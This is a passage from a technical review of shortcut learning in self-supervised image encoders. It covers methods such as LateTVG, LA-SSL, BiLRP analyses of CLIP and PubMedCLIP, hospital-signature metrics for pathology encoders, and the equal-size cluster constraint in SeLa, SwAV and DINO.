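Equalising the groups helped on CelebA and MetaShift, made almost no difference on Waterbirds, and did serious harm on the other two datasets. A standard correction for supervised training can therefore fail in self-supervised training, even with a true group label for every image. These results do not prove that the links caused the harm, because discarding images leaves less to learn from and repeating the rare ones makes the data less varied.

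The supervised encoders did better on four of the five datasets, but much of the gap is due to the self-supervised encoders being weaker in general, so it does not clearly show that self-supervised training amplifies the bias. On MetaShift, SimSiam averaged 55.8% over all images, compared with 89.8% for the supervised encoder. On Waterbirds, SimSiam averaged 50.7%, which is about chance level, so its worst-group figure is weak evidence about shortcuts.

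### LateTVG

LateTVG (late-layer transformation-based view generation) changes the encoder rather than the images. An earlier workshop paper on the method, *Exploring Spurious Learning in Self-Supervised Representations*, reported that the later layers of a self-supervised encoder hold a disproportionate amount of spurious information, while core features appear throughout. LateTVG therefore disrupts the later layers:

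1. Make two augmented views of an image.
2. Pass one view through the encoder.
3. Pass the other through a copy of the encoder in which the smallest weights in the last few layers are set to zero.
4. Train the encoder to give both views similar representations.

A feature that depends on the deleted weights no longer helps match the views, so the encoder has to rely on other features. The method needs no group labels during pretraining.

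The table above gives the average of the five best pruning settings, because the paper's headline results contain an error. They list LateTVG's worst-group accuracy on MetaShift as 79.6% and its average accuracy as 70.1%, but average accuracy can't be lower than worst-group accuracy. The figures for the coloured digits and Waterbirds have the same error. In the more reliable five-setting averages, LateTVG gained 18 points on MetaShift, 11 on CIFAR-10 with coloured lines and 4 on CelebA, and lost 3.5 on the coloured digits. Choosing the best five settings still favours LateTVG somewhat, since ordinary training had no pruning settings to choose from. The workshop paper had found no improvement on MetaShift, so the 18-point gain there may depend on details of the set-up.

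On CelebA, LateTVG also weakened the link between groups that share only gender and strengthened the link between groups that share only hair colour, as intended. Measured by the error in separating the groups, the gender link fell from 18.9% to 15.8% and the hair colour link rose from 15.7% to 17.9%. On Waterbirds, the link between groups that share only a background barely changed (44.9% to 44.6%) and remained much stronger than the link between groups that share only a class.

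Pretraining on more varied images helped more than LateTVG did. A SimSiam encoder trained on ImageNet, with only a new head fitted to each dataset, reached worst-group accuracies of 79.3% on Waterbirds, 69.5% on MetaShift and 84.4% on CelebA. Where the shortcut is known, the views can also be changed. Yadav and colleagues repainted the backgrounds, which directly weakens the link to the background.

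### Sampling images by how fast the encoder learns them

If the shortcut were known, another remedy would be to fill each batch with images that share it, so that the network could not use it to tell them apart. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, look for an alternative that needs no labels. They found that during SimCLR training, the two views of an image become similar sooner if the image agrees with the spurious correlation than if it conflicts. Supervised networks also learn agreeing examples sooner, which is why JTT can find conflicting examples by checking which ones the network misclassifies.

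Their method, LA-SSL, keeps a running average $s_i$ of the similarity between the two views of image $i$, and samples the image in proportion to

$$h(s_i) = \max\big(0,\; s^* - \gamma\,(s_i - s^*)\big)$$

where $s^*$ is a low percentile of all the averages and $\gamma$ sets how strongly speed counts. If $s^*$ is 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 2, an image with a similarity of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with a similarity of 0.8 gets 0.2. Images at 0.9 or above drop out until their average falls or the threshold rises.

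Zhu and colleagues tested LA-SSL on a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually has its own type of image corruption, such as a kind of noise. They trained both the encoders and the linear heads on these biased images, then tested them on images with random corruption. The table shows accuracy for several self-supervised methods. Barlow Twins matches views without negatives.

| Method | 95% of images agree | With LA-SSL | 99.5% of images agree | With LA-SSL |
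|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 44.1% | 48.0% | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 47.8% | 51.5% | 22.1% | 25.1% |
| SimSiam | 21.2% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 14.7% |
| DINO | 52.8% | 54.7% | 30.3% | 32.9% |

LA-SSL improved every method, but its gains were smaller than the differences between methods. SimSiam scored low, so other self-supervised methods might have given better results than those of Hamidieh and colleagues, who mostly used SimSiam.

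The gains on real images were small. The classifier recognised 38.9% of blond men in CelebA as blond, up from 37.2%, and 34.8% of normal chest X-rays from patients over 90 as normal, up from 31.6%. Slow learning is also an imperfect sign of conflict, since an image may be slow to learn because it is cluttered or cropping changes it a lot.

LA-SSL helped by guessing which images conflict, while equalising the true groups often did not help, possibly because the two studies used different heads. Zhu and colleagues fitted their heads on biased data, so the heads could benefit from a change in the features' relative strength even if the encoder learned nothing new. Consistent with this, LA-SSL spread the variation in the representation more evenly across directions, much as whitening does. In both studies, giving more weight to rare or slowly learned images helped on CelebA.

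## Chest X-rays, trucks and fish: right answers for wrong reasons

Hospitals differ in their equipment and in how many of their patients have a given disease, so a network can use signs of the hospital as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a supervised network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of one system's images and 1.2% of the other's. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the two systems combined, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on each system separately and 0.815 at a third. Ranking the combined images by hospital system alone gave 0.861, and another network identified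 the hospital system of more than 99.9% of images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that COVID-19 detectors lost half their performance at new hospitals. Swapping the printed markers for the patient's left or right side between images changed the detectors' predictions.

### A COVID-19 classifier on a frozen encoder

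Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same fault in encoders trained without class labels, and they count encoders trained on captions in this group. Their preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, begins with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on captioned radiology images.

The researchers froze PubMedCLIP and fitted a linear classifier to detect COVID-19. All 342 positive X-rays came from a varied collection on GitHub, which also supplied 193 negatives. The other 2,597 negatives came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). DeGrave and colleagues had criticised detectors trained on these two sources because any difference between the sources can reveal the diagnosis.

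The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative images, was 88.6%. It got every NIH image right, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%. It wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in ten of the 25 GitHub negatives in the test set, or 40%. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 61%.

The linear classifier could have learned this shortcut from its own training data. About 94% of its negative training images came from the NIH and none of its positive ones did, so any mark typical of NIH images predicted a negative. The researchers didn't test any other encoder on this task, so it is hard to judge how much of the error was due to PubMedCLIP.

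### Splitting a similarity into pairs of features

To examine the encoder directly, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, a method that explains why an encoder represents two images as similar. It measures similarity as the dot product of the two representations:

$$y = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

Here $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the representation of image $x$. BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces one output of a network back to the pixels. Starting at the output, LRP divides each neuron's value among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer. BiLRP does this for both images and multiplies the results:

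$$\text{BiLRP}(y) = \sum_k \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x)\big) \otimes \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x')\big)$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every part of one image is paired with every part of the other. Suppose one number in the representation is 4 for the first X-ray, with 3 coming from printed text and 1 from the lungs. For the second X-ray it is 5, with 4 from text and 1 from the lungs. This number adds 20 to the similarity:

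| | Text in second image | Lungs in second image |
|---|---|---|
| **Text in first image** | 12 | 3 |
| **Lungs in first image** | 4 | 1 |

Text in both images therefore accounts for 60% of the similarity, and lungs in both for 5%.

For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, BiLRP attributed PubMedCLIP's similarity scores to printed annotations. These similarities affect the diagnosis because the linear classifier's score can be written as a weighted sum of an image's similarities to the training images. Ordinary LRP on the classifier showed that marks in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19. The GitHub negatives had different marks from the NIH ones, which would explain the false positives.

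BiLRP needs neither source labels nor a suspected shortcut, so it can help find shortcuts that nobody has noticed, but its output still needs checking. DeGrave and colleagues edited the marks on their X-rays and measured the effect, while Kauffmann and colleagues ran this kind of test only on photographs of trucks. According to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP.

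### Logos on trucks and people with fish

Kauffmann and colleagues then fitted linear classifiers on four frozen encoders to distinguish eight ImageNet truck classes and sixteen fish classes. BiLRP suggested that CLIP matched garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of some photographs, so they added a similar logo to every test image. For the fish, they tested photographs with people separately and gave less weight to classes with many such photographs.

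| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | All fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

Adding the logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points, or 18 of the 400 test images, and barely lowered that of the other encoders. With the logo added, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were images it labelled "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the others. The logo is a shortcut of the same kind as the watermark on ImageNet's cartons. Removing the ten channels in an early layer that responded most to text brought CLIP's accuracy back to 85.0%, with or without the logo. Removing twenty reduced both scores to 81.2%.

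The fish results are harder to interpret. On photographs with people, the supervised encoder lost 2.0 points, SimCLR 3.6 and Barlow Twins 7.5. But all four encoders also scored lower on photographs without people than on the full set. The two subsets make up the full set, so part of these losses must come from a change in how much each class counts. Averaged over both subsets, CLIP and the supervised encoder lost about 3 points, SimCLR 4 and Barlow Twins 5, so the supervised encoder's advantage is smaller than it appears on photographs with people alone.

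The types of error are better evidence of a shortcut. On photographs with people, more than 70% of the errors with SimCLR and Barlow Twins were predictions of one of the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people, such as coho salmon and sturgeon, compared with 55.4% for the supervised encoder. The LRP maps are consistent with this. They highlight people's bodies for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, faces for CLIP, and mainly the fish for the supervised encoder.

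### Training method or training data?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such faults arise more from the training method than from the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins match random crops of a photograph. A person in the middle appears in most of the crops, but a logo in the corner is absent from many of them. For CLIP, printed text or a recognisable face often helps identify the right caption.

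This explanation is plausible, but comparing CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins cannot confirm it, because CLIP learned from captioned web images and the other two from ImageNet. The supervised encoder is a closer comparison, since it has the same architecture as SimCLR and Barlow Twins and trained on the same ImageNet photographs. But it also trained on labels for the trucks and fish in the test, so its stability may reflect better features for those classes rather than a general advantage of labels. In Shi and colleagues' test, where the digit always agreed with the label, self-supervised training kept the harder feature that supervised training lost.

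The data also affect whether a feature does harm. An encoder that emphasises people causes errors in fish classification only if some kinds of fish appear with people more often than others.

Kauffmann and colleagues have clearer support for their claim in D2Neighbors, a simple detector of manufacturing defects. It compares each picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of defect-free products. Because it learns no features, fine noise always adds to the measured difference between pictures, however many it has for comparison. When the researchers switched to a better resizing method that removes such noise, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Blurring the pictures first almost eliminated this loss. The fault clearly lay in the detector's design, but this is weak evidence about encoders such as SimCLR, which can learn to ignore noise.

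### A planted shortcut in chest X-rays

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, report a case in which training on text seemed to protect a model from shortcuts. They gave each of five chest conditions its own symbol and printed symbols on the training X-rays. About 81% of the images had the symbols for the conditions present, 9% had those for the conditions absent, and 10% had none. They trained one ResNet-50 on the condition labels and another, in the style of CLIP, to match X-rays with radiologists' reports. They then trained both further on a small set of X-rays without symbols.

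The table gives the average AUC. In the agreeing test, the symbol for a condition appears on every X-ray that shows the condition, and in the conflicting test, the symbol appears on every X-ray that doesn't show it.

| Model | No symbols | Symbols agree | Symbols conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, before further training | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Image–text, before further training | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
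| Supervised, after further training | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Image–text, after further training | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

Palepu and Beam attribute the image–text model's advantage to the reports, which are more detailed than yes-or-no labels. But before the further training, this model also relied heavily on the symbols, and its AUC was 0.165 when they conflicted. The reports never mention the symbols, but they describe the conditions the symbols indicate, so the encoder can still use a symbol to find the matching report.

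Most of the difference appeared during the further training, and part of it may be due to the head. The image–text model received a new head, trained only on X-rays without symbols. The supervised model kept its old head, which had already learned to use the symbols, and training on X-rays without them provided little signal to unlearn this.

These results are compatible with those for PubMedCLIP. Palepu and Beam's image encoder started from ImageNet training rather than from CLIP, so it had not learned CLIP's sensitivity to printed text. In both studies, training on images and text produced an encoder that represented marks unrelated to the disease.

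### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and pathology encoders, most of them self-supervised, represent these differences. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* introduced a robustness index to measure the influence of these differences. For each image, the index takes the 50 images with the most similar representations and counts how many share its cancer type and how many come from the same hospital. It then adds up each count over the whole dataset and divides the cancer-type total by the hospital total. Of the ten encoders tested, Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 and only Virchow2, at 1.2, scored above 1.

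Linear classifiers identified which hospital an image came from with 99.3% accuracy, using Phikon-v2's representations. This hospital information also contributed to mistakes. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 predicted the wrong cancer, more than 95% of the closest images that led to the error came from the same hospital as the test image, compared with 20% expected by chance.

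A later version of the index runs from 0 to 1 and counts only two kinds of neighbour. $SO$ is the number with the same tissue class but another hospital, and $OS$ is the number with another class but the same hospital:

$$\text{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

It belongs to PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that many images have neither kind of neighbour close by. On Camelyon, a set of cancer slides, only 10% to 46% of the images counted towards the index, depending on the encoder. Their alternative, CRoMa, gives every image a score:

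$$\text{CRoMa} = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

Here $d_{SO}$ is the average distance to the five nearest images of the first kind, and $d_{OS}$ is the same average for the second kind. If these distances are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.2. A negative score means that the hospital affects the distances more than the tissue class does.

Grisi and colleagues tested 20 encoders on Camelyon in July 2026. Nearest-neighbour classifiers identified the hospital with balanced accuracy of 91% to 100%, and tumours with 93% to 99%. The median CRoMa ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, and was positive for 13 encoders. Even with the best encoder, 9% of images scored zero or below.

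The score also predicted how much accuracy an encoder would lose to a shortcut. The researchers trained linear heads on data in which hospital and tissue class were increasingly correlated, and encoders with a higher median CRoMa lost less accuracy. The rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets when the test images came from hospitals seen in training, and 0.64 to 0.85 for new hospitals, where unfamiliar staining also affects accuracy.

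The researchers also tested a DINOv2 encoder trained on ordinary photographs, and its median CRoMa of 0.05 was higher than that of 11 of the 20 pathology encoders. Most pathology encoders also use DINO or DINOv2 training, so training on tissue images may itself have led some of them to emphasise hospital signatures. But the models differ in other ways too, and the DINOv2 encoder was slightly worse at recognising tumours than any of the pathology encoders.

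Older networks are not necessarily safer. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that twelve pathology encoders consistently outperformed ResNets, both on images altered in eleven realistic ways and on data unlike the training set. An encoder can carry a strong hospital signature and still generalise better than a weaker encoder.

### Training an encoder to ignore the scanner

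*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a method published in November that alters the encoder itself. It uses images of the same pieces of tissue under 13 stains and seven scanners, some of which the researchers held back for testing. The encoder is trained to match an image of a spot of tissue to the same spot among 900 images made with a different combination of stain and scanner. All 900 share that combination, so neither stain nor scanner can help identify the match. The method needs no diagnoses and trains added weights equal to less than 5% of the encoder's size.

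SPECTRA raised the average PathoROB index of all seven encoders tested. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.470 to 0.836, and the other six reached 0.89 to 0.91. Tissue classification accuracy on the same benchmark changed by at most half a point. The researchers used this index to decide when to stop training, so the gains may be slightly inflated, but every encoder's average performance on 38 other cancer classification tasks also improved. For several encoders, prediction confidence became a less reliable guide to accuracy.

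### Separating the disease from the confounder

SPECTRA depends on having the same tissue under different conditions. A patient's sex cannot be varied like this, so another remedy is to keep information about sex out of the part of the representation used for diagnosis. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared ways of doing this in supervised networks. In one test, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and 95% of the training X-rays showed either men with the condition or women without it.

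Most of the methods split the representation into two halves, $z_1$ for the disease and $z_2$ for the patient's sex, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

The first term is the average error in predicting disease from one half and sex from the other. $D$ measures the statistical dependence between the halves, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. One choice of $D$ is distance correlation, which measures how strongly pairs of images that are far apart in one half tend to be far apart in the other. Another is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one half reveals about the other, but a second network has to estimate it. Adversarial training instead uses a single representation and trains the encoder so that a classifier fails to predict the patient's sex from it.

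The table gives AUC on test images with the correlation reversed. It also gives the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier at predicting sex from the part of the representation used for the disease, where chance is 50%. Rebalancing means repeating images from the rare groups.

| Method | AUC, correlation reversed | Sex predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% |
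| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% |

Models trained with rebalancing alone diagnosed the condition about as well as those trained with the best methods, but their representations kept more information about sex that a later head could use. Distance correlation did little without rebalancing, perhaps because two halves of a representation cannot be independent if they correctly predict correlated labels. This cannot be the whole explanation, since mutual information worked well on the same skewed data, although it needed much more training.

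The benefit of combining methods was clearer on eye scans, where Müller and Berens added an artificial noise pattern as the shortcut. With the correlation reversed, AUC was 0.74 for standard training, 0.90 for rebalancing and 0.98 for rebalancing with distance correlation. All these methods need a label for the confounder on every training image.

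## Self-labelling by clustering and the cues its clusters follow

Many methods for correcting shortcuts need confounder labels for the training images. Self-labelling starts with neither confounder labels nor class labels, so training reinforces whatever cue the clusters follow.

### DeepCluster

Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, made this approach work on ImageNet with a method called DeepCluster. It repeats two steps:

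1. Run every image through the network and group the representations into clusters with K-means.
2. Train the network to predict each image's cluster number from random crops and mirror images.

The network starts with random weights, so the first clusters depend on untrained features. These features still carry some information, because convolutional filters respond to local patterns whatever their weights. A classifier on top of an AlexNet (an early convolutional network) with random weights reaches about 12% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 0.1% for guessing. DeepCluster builds on this weak signal, and its clusters matched ImageNet's classes more closely as training went on.

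The features given to K-means largely determine which cue the clusters follow. *DualToken* (2025) clustered ImageNet's validation images twice, using an early and a late layer of SigLIP. With the early layer, the clusters tended to follow colour and texture; one held scaly surfaces, for example, and others held images dominated by a single colour. With the late layer, the clusters mostly followed the content of the images. The researchers judged the clusters by eye, but the images and the algorithm were the same both times, so the difference must come from the features.

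When Caron and colleagues trained DeepCluster on colour images, most filters in the network's first layer captured only colour. They therefore applied Sobel filters to remove colour from the images and emphasise edges, and the first layer then learned to detect edges. Like the removal of colour fringes by Doersch and colleagues, this fix works only for a cue that somebody has noticed. Some filters in the last convolutional layer still responded to photographic style, such as a blurred background.

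### The collapse to a single label

DeepCluster's two steps do not minimise a common loss. In *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi derive both steps from one loss. Their method, SeLa, minimises the usual cross-entropy over the labels $y_i$ as well as the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,y}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

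With fixed human labels, this is standard training. If the labels can change too, the easiest solution is to give every image the same label. The network then predicts that label every time and reaches zero loss without learning anything about the images.

DeepCluster avoids this collapse by splitting other clusters to refill empty ones, and by sampling training images equally from every cluster so that large clusters do not dominate. SeLa instead adds an equal-size constraint to the optimisation itself, which requires each of the $K$ clusters to receive $N/K$ of the $N$ images.

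### Assigning the labels

Finding the best labels for a given network is then an optimal transport problem, like shipping goods from suppliers to customers as cheaply as possible. Each image supplies one unit, each cluster must receive $N/K$ units, and assigning image $i$ to cluster $y$ costs $-\log p(y \mid x_i)$. If $Q_{yi}$ is the share of image $i$ that goes to cluster $y$, the problem is

$$\min_{Q \ge 0} \; -\sum_{y,i} Q_{yi} \log p(y \mid x_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i Q_{yi} = \frac{N}{K}, \quad \sum_y Q_{yi} = 1$$

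Suppose there are four images and two clusters, and the network gives these probabilities:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Cluster B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Cluster A is more probable than cluster B for every image, so putting all four in A gives the lowest loss, 1.20. The equal-size constraint requires two images in each cluster. The equal split with the lowest loss, 2.45, puts images 1 and 2 in A and images 3 and 4 in B. The reverse assignment would have a loss of 4.78.

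Standard solvers are too slow for millions of images and thousands of clusters. SeLa therefore finds an approximate solution with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which only rescales the table:

1. Raise every probability to a power $\lambda$.
2. Rescale each row so that it adds up to $N/K$, here 2.
3. Rescale each column so that it adds up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns both have nearly the right totals.

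With $\lambda = 1$, the share of each image that goes to cluster A changes as follows:

| Stage | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Rows rescaled | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Columns rescaled | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 2.09 |
| After many rounds | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 2.00 |

For image 1, rescaling the rows gives 0.60 for A and 0.20 for B, and dividing 0.60 by their sum gives A a share of 0.75. In the final row, images 1 and 2 belong mostly to A and images 3 and 4 mostly to B. A larger $\lambda$ moves the shares closer to 0 or 1. With $\lambda = 5$, the final shares for A are 0.995, 0.783, 0.196 and 0.026.

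Image 3 ends up in B although the network gave A a probability of 70%. The constraint limits how many images each cluster can take, so small differences between images can decide their labels. Training the network to predict those labels then strengthens whatever features distinguish images 1 and 2 from images 3 and 4.

SeLa alternates between this assignment and ordinary training. Assigning labels to all of ImageNet takes about two minutes. Updating the labels 80 times over 160 passes through the data worked best, and a linear probe on AlexNet's fourth block then reached 44.7% accuracy, compared with 18.3% when the network trained only on its initial random labels.

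The final labels contain most of what the method has learned. When Asano and colleagues trained a new AlexNet from scratch on the labels from an earlier one, it reached 46.5% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for the original. A network trained on another model's cluster labels would therefore probably pick up any bias in them.

### From SeLa to SwAV and DINO

SeLa assigns labels to the whole dataset at once, while SwAV (2020) assigns them one batch at a time. SwAV compares two augmented views of each image with a set of learned cluster centres, called prototypes, and uses Sinkhorn-Knopp to balance the assignments within the batch. The network then learns to predict one view's assignment from the other view.

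*Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (Darcet, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2025) traces the development of these methods from DeepCluster through SwAV to DINO. DINO uses the output of its teacher, a slowly updated copy of the network, as a soft cluster assignment, without a separate clustering step. iBOT later applied the same idea to individual patches, and DINOv2 combines DINO and iBOT and uses Sinkhorn-Knopp again.

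DINO balances its clusters by centring, which lowers the scores of clusters that have recently been popular. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024), in *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods*, show that a close variant of centring matches one round of Sinkhorn-Knopp. If $l_k$ is an image's score for cluster $k$ and $\bar p_k$ is that cluster's average probability over the batch, one round gives

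$$\tilde p_k \propto e^{\,l_k - \log \bar p_k}$$

Centring replaces the batch average with a running average over many batches. In the four-image example, the averages are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and the formula gives exactly the "columns rescaled" row. DINO therefore also favours clusters of equal size, though less strictly than SeLa.

### When two cues split the images equally

The equal-size constraint prevents the collapse to a single label, but it may not determine which cue the clusters follow. As an illustration, take 100 invented bird photographs and two clusters:

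| | On water | On land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Landbirds | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Splitting the photographs by species gives two clusters of 50, and so does splitting them by background. Both splits satisfy the constraint equally well, so the initial features and the augmentations determine which one the method finds.

Suppose the initial representation places the two backgrounds 5 units apart and the two species 1 unit apart. Splitting the images by background then reduces the average squared distance between an image and its cluster centre by 6.41, while splitting by species reduces it by 4.25, so k-means would choose the background. DeepCluster whitens the representation before clustering, which removes the advantage of a cue with a larger scale. With only these two cues, both splits would then reduce the average squared distance by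 the same amount. In a real network, the background may affect many more directions of the representation than the bird does, and whitening would not correct for that.

Cropping can favour the background too. Suppose every crop shows some background, but a third of the crops miss the bird. A network can predict background labels from any crop, so the loss for those labels can fall to zero. When the bird is missing, the network can only predict species labels from the background, which is right 90% of the time and gives an average loss of 0.33. The loss for species labels over all crops therefore cannot fall below 0.11. SeLa chooses labels and weights to minimise the same loss, so it would favour the background. Repainting the background at random in each view would make it favour species instead. The augmentation links that Hamidieh and colleagues measured on Waterbirds also suggest that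 augmentation can favour the background.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that supervised networks favour simple cues such as colour when several cues predict the label equally well. Clustering could well also favour such cues, and it has no human labels to correct this preference.

Training on the clusters can then reinforce whichever cue they follow. In the supervised case, the ten conflicting photographs are labelled with the correct species, so a network that relies on the background gets them wrong and can reduce its error by learning shape. If the clusters follow the background, the same photographs are labelled by background, and a network that relies on shape gets them wrong. Training separates the backgrounds further, and the next round of clusters can follow them more closely, which would amplify the bias. If the early clusters happened to follow species, the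 same process would reduce the bias.

With more clusters, the labels can depend on both species and background. For example, each of 20 clusters of five photographs could contain a single species on a single background, and the network would need both cues to predict the labels. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, DeepCluster worked best with 10,000 clusters and SeLa with 3,000. But the extra clusters can also divide images by colour, pose or camera, so they do not guarantee that the network learns the class.

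### When the classes are unequal

The equal-size constraint can also prevent clusters from matching the class. In another illustration, 90 of 100 photographs show waterbirds and 10 show landbirds, and half of each kind are bright and half are dark. The closest that two clusters of 50 can come to matching the species is one with 50 waterbirds and one with 40 waterbirds and all 10 landbirds. A network that recognised species perfectly but used nothing else would have an average loss of 0.62 on these labels, only slightly better than the 0.69 of random guessing. Clustering by brightness satisfies the constraint exactly and allows a loss of zero.

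The number of clusters matters here too. With ten clusters of ten photographs, nine could contain only waterbirds and one only landbirds. This may explain why SeLa coped well with unequal classes in its developers' test. Asano and colleagues removed 10% of one CIFAR-10 class, 20% of the next and so on, and trained with 128 clusters. The accuracy of a linear head fell from 79.8% to 77.2% with SeLa, and from 90.2% to 86.8% with supervised training. They conclude that SeLa does not need classes of equal size, but with 128 clusters for ten classes, clusters could easily follow class despite the equal-size constraint.

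Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, tested a much harder case. They call the preference for equal clusters the uniform cluster prior and show mathematically that it extends well beyond SeLa. SwAV's loss is a form of K-means with a fixed, equal cluster size. MSN, which matches a partly hidden view of an image to another view through shared prototypes, has a softer version. It minimises

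$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} H(p_n^+, p_n) \;-\; \lambda H(\bar p)$$

where $p_n$ and $p_n^+$ are the cluster probabilities for two views of image $n$, $H(p_n^+, p_n)$ is the cross-entropy between them, and $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the average assignment $\bar p$. This entropy is highest when the images use all the clusters equally.

Contrastive methods share the preference although they have no explicit clusters. Assran and colleagues prove that VICReg, which matches views while spreading out the representations, amounts to a kind of K-means when the matching term has much more weight than the spreading term. They cite earlier work showing that SimCLR's loss is equivalent to VICReg's under mild conditions.

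To test the effect, they pretrained encoders on ImageNet with batches drawn from either 960 classes or only a few (two for MSN and VICReg, eight for SimCLR). Each image was equally likely to appear over the course of training in both cases, so only the mix within batches changed. For comparison, they included two methods that don't balance representations across a batch: MAE, and data2vec, which predicts the representations of hidden parts of an image. The table shows the change in points when batches came from few classes.

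| Method | ImageNet classes | Plant and animal species | Types of place | Distance to objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN | −17.7 | −15.1 | −4.6 | +1.9 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −17.3 | −6.0 | +0.7 |
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −8.0 | −5.2 | +0.9 |
| data2vec | −0.8 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| MAE | −0.1 | +1.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

In a batch of 1,024 images from two classes, MSN cannot spread the images evenly over many prototypes by class alone, so it has to use other differences. Pictures generated from the prototypes suggested that these differences were often in shape, pose or texture, while prototypes from ordinary batches tended to match whole classes. The encoders trained on two-class batches became much worse at recognising objects but no worse at judging distance on this test, which fits a shift towards simpler features.

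SimCLR's smaller loss does not show that it is less sensitive, because its batches had four times as many classes. Robinson and colleagues' theorem about features that an image shares with its negatives offers a related explanation for the drop, since about an eighth of the negatives share the image's class when a batch has eight classes.

The test is deliberately extreme, since an ordinary batch from a large collection would rarely contain only two kinds of object. It did not include SwAV or DINO, although the theory covers SwAV. SeLa should be less affected by the mix within a batch because it balances its labels over the whole dataset.

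### Allowing clusters of unequal size

Assran and colleagues propose replacing the preference for equal clusters with one for a chosen distribution $\pi$. Their method, PMSN, minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} H(p_n^+, p_n) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \pi), \qquad \pi_k \propto \frac{1}{k^{\tau}}$$

The KL term measures how far the average assignment is from $\pi$. Here $\pi$ is a power law, with a few large clusters and many small ones. With $\tau = 0$, all clusters have the same size. With $\tau = 0.25$ and 1,000 clusters, the largest should be about 5.6 times the size of the smallest.

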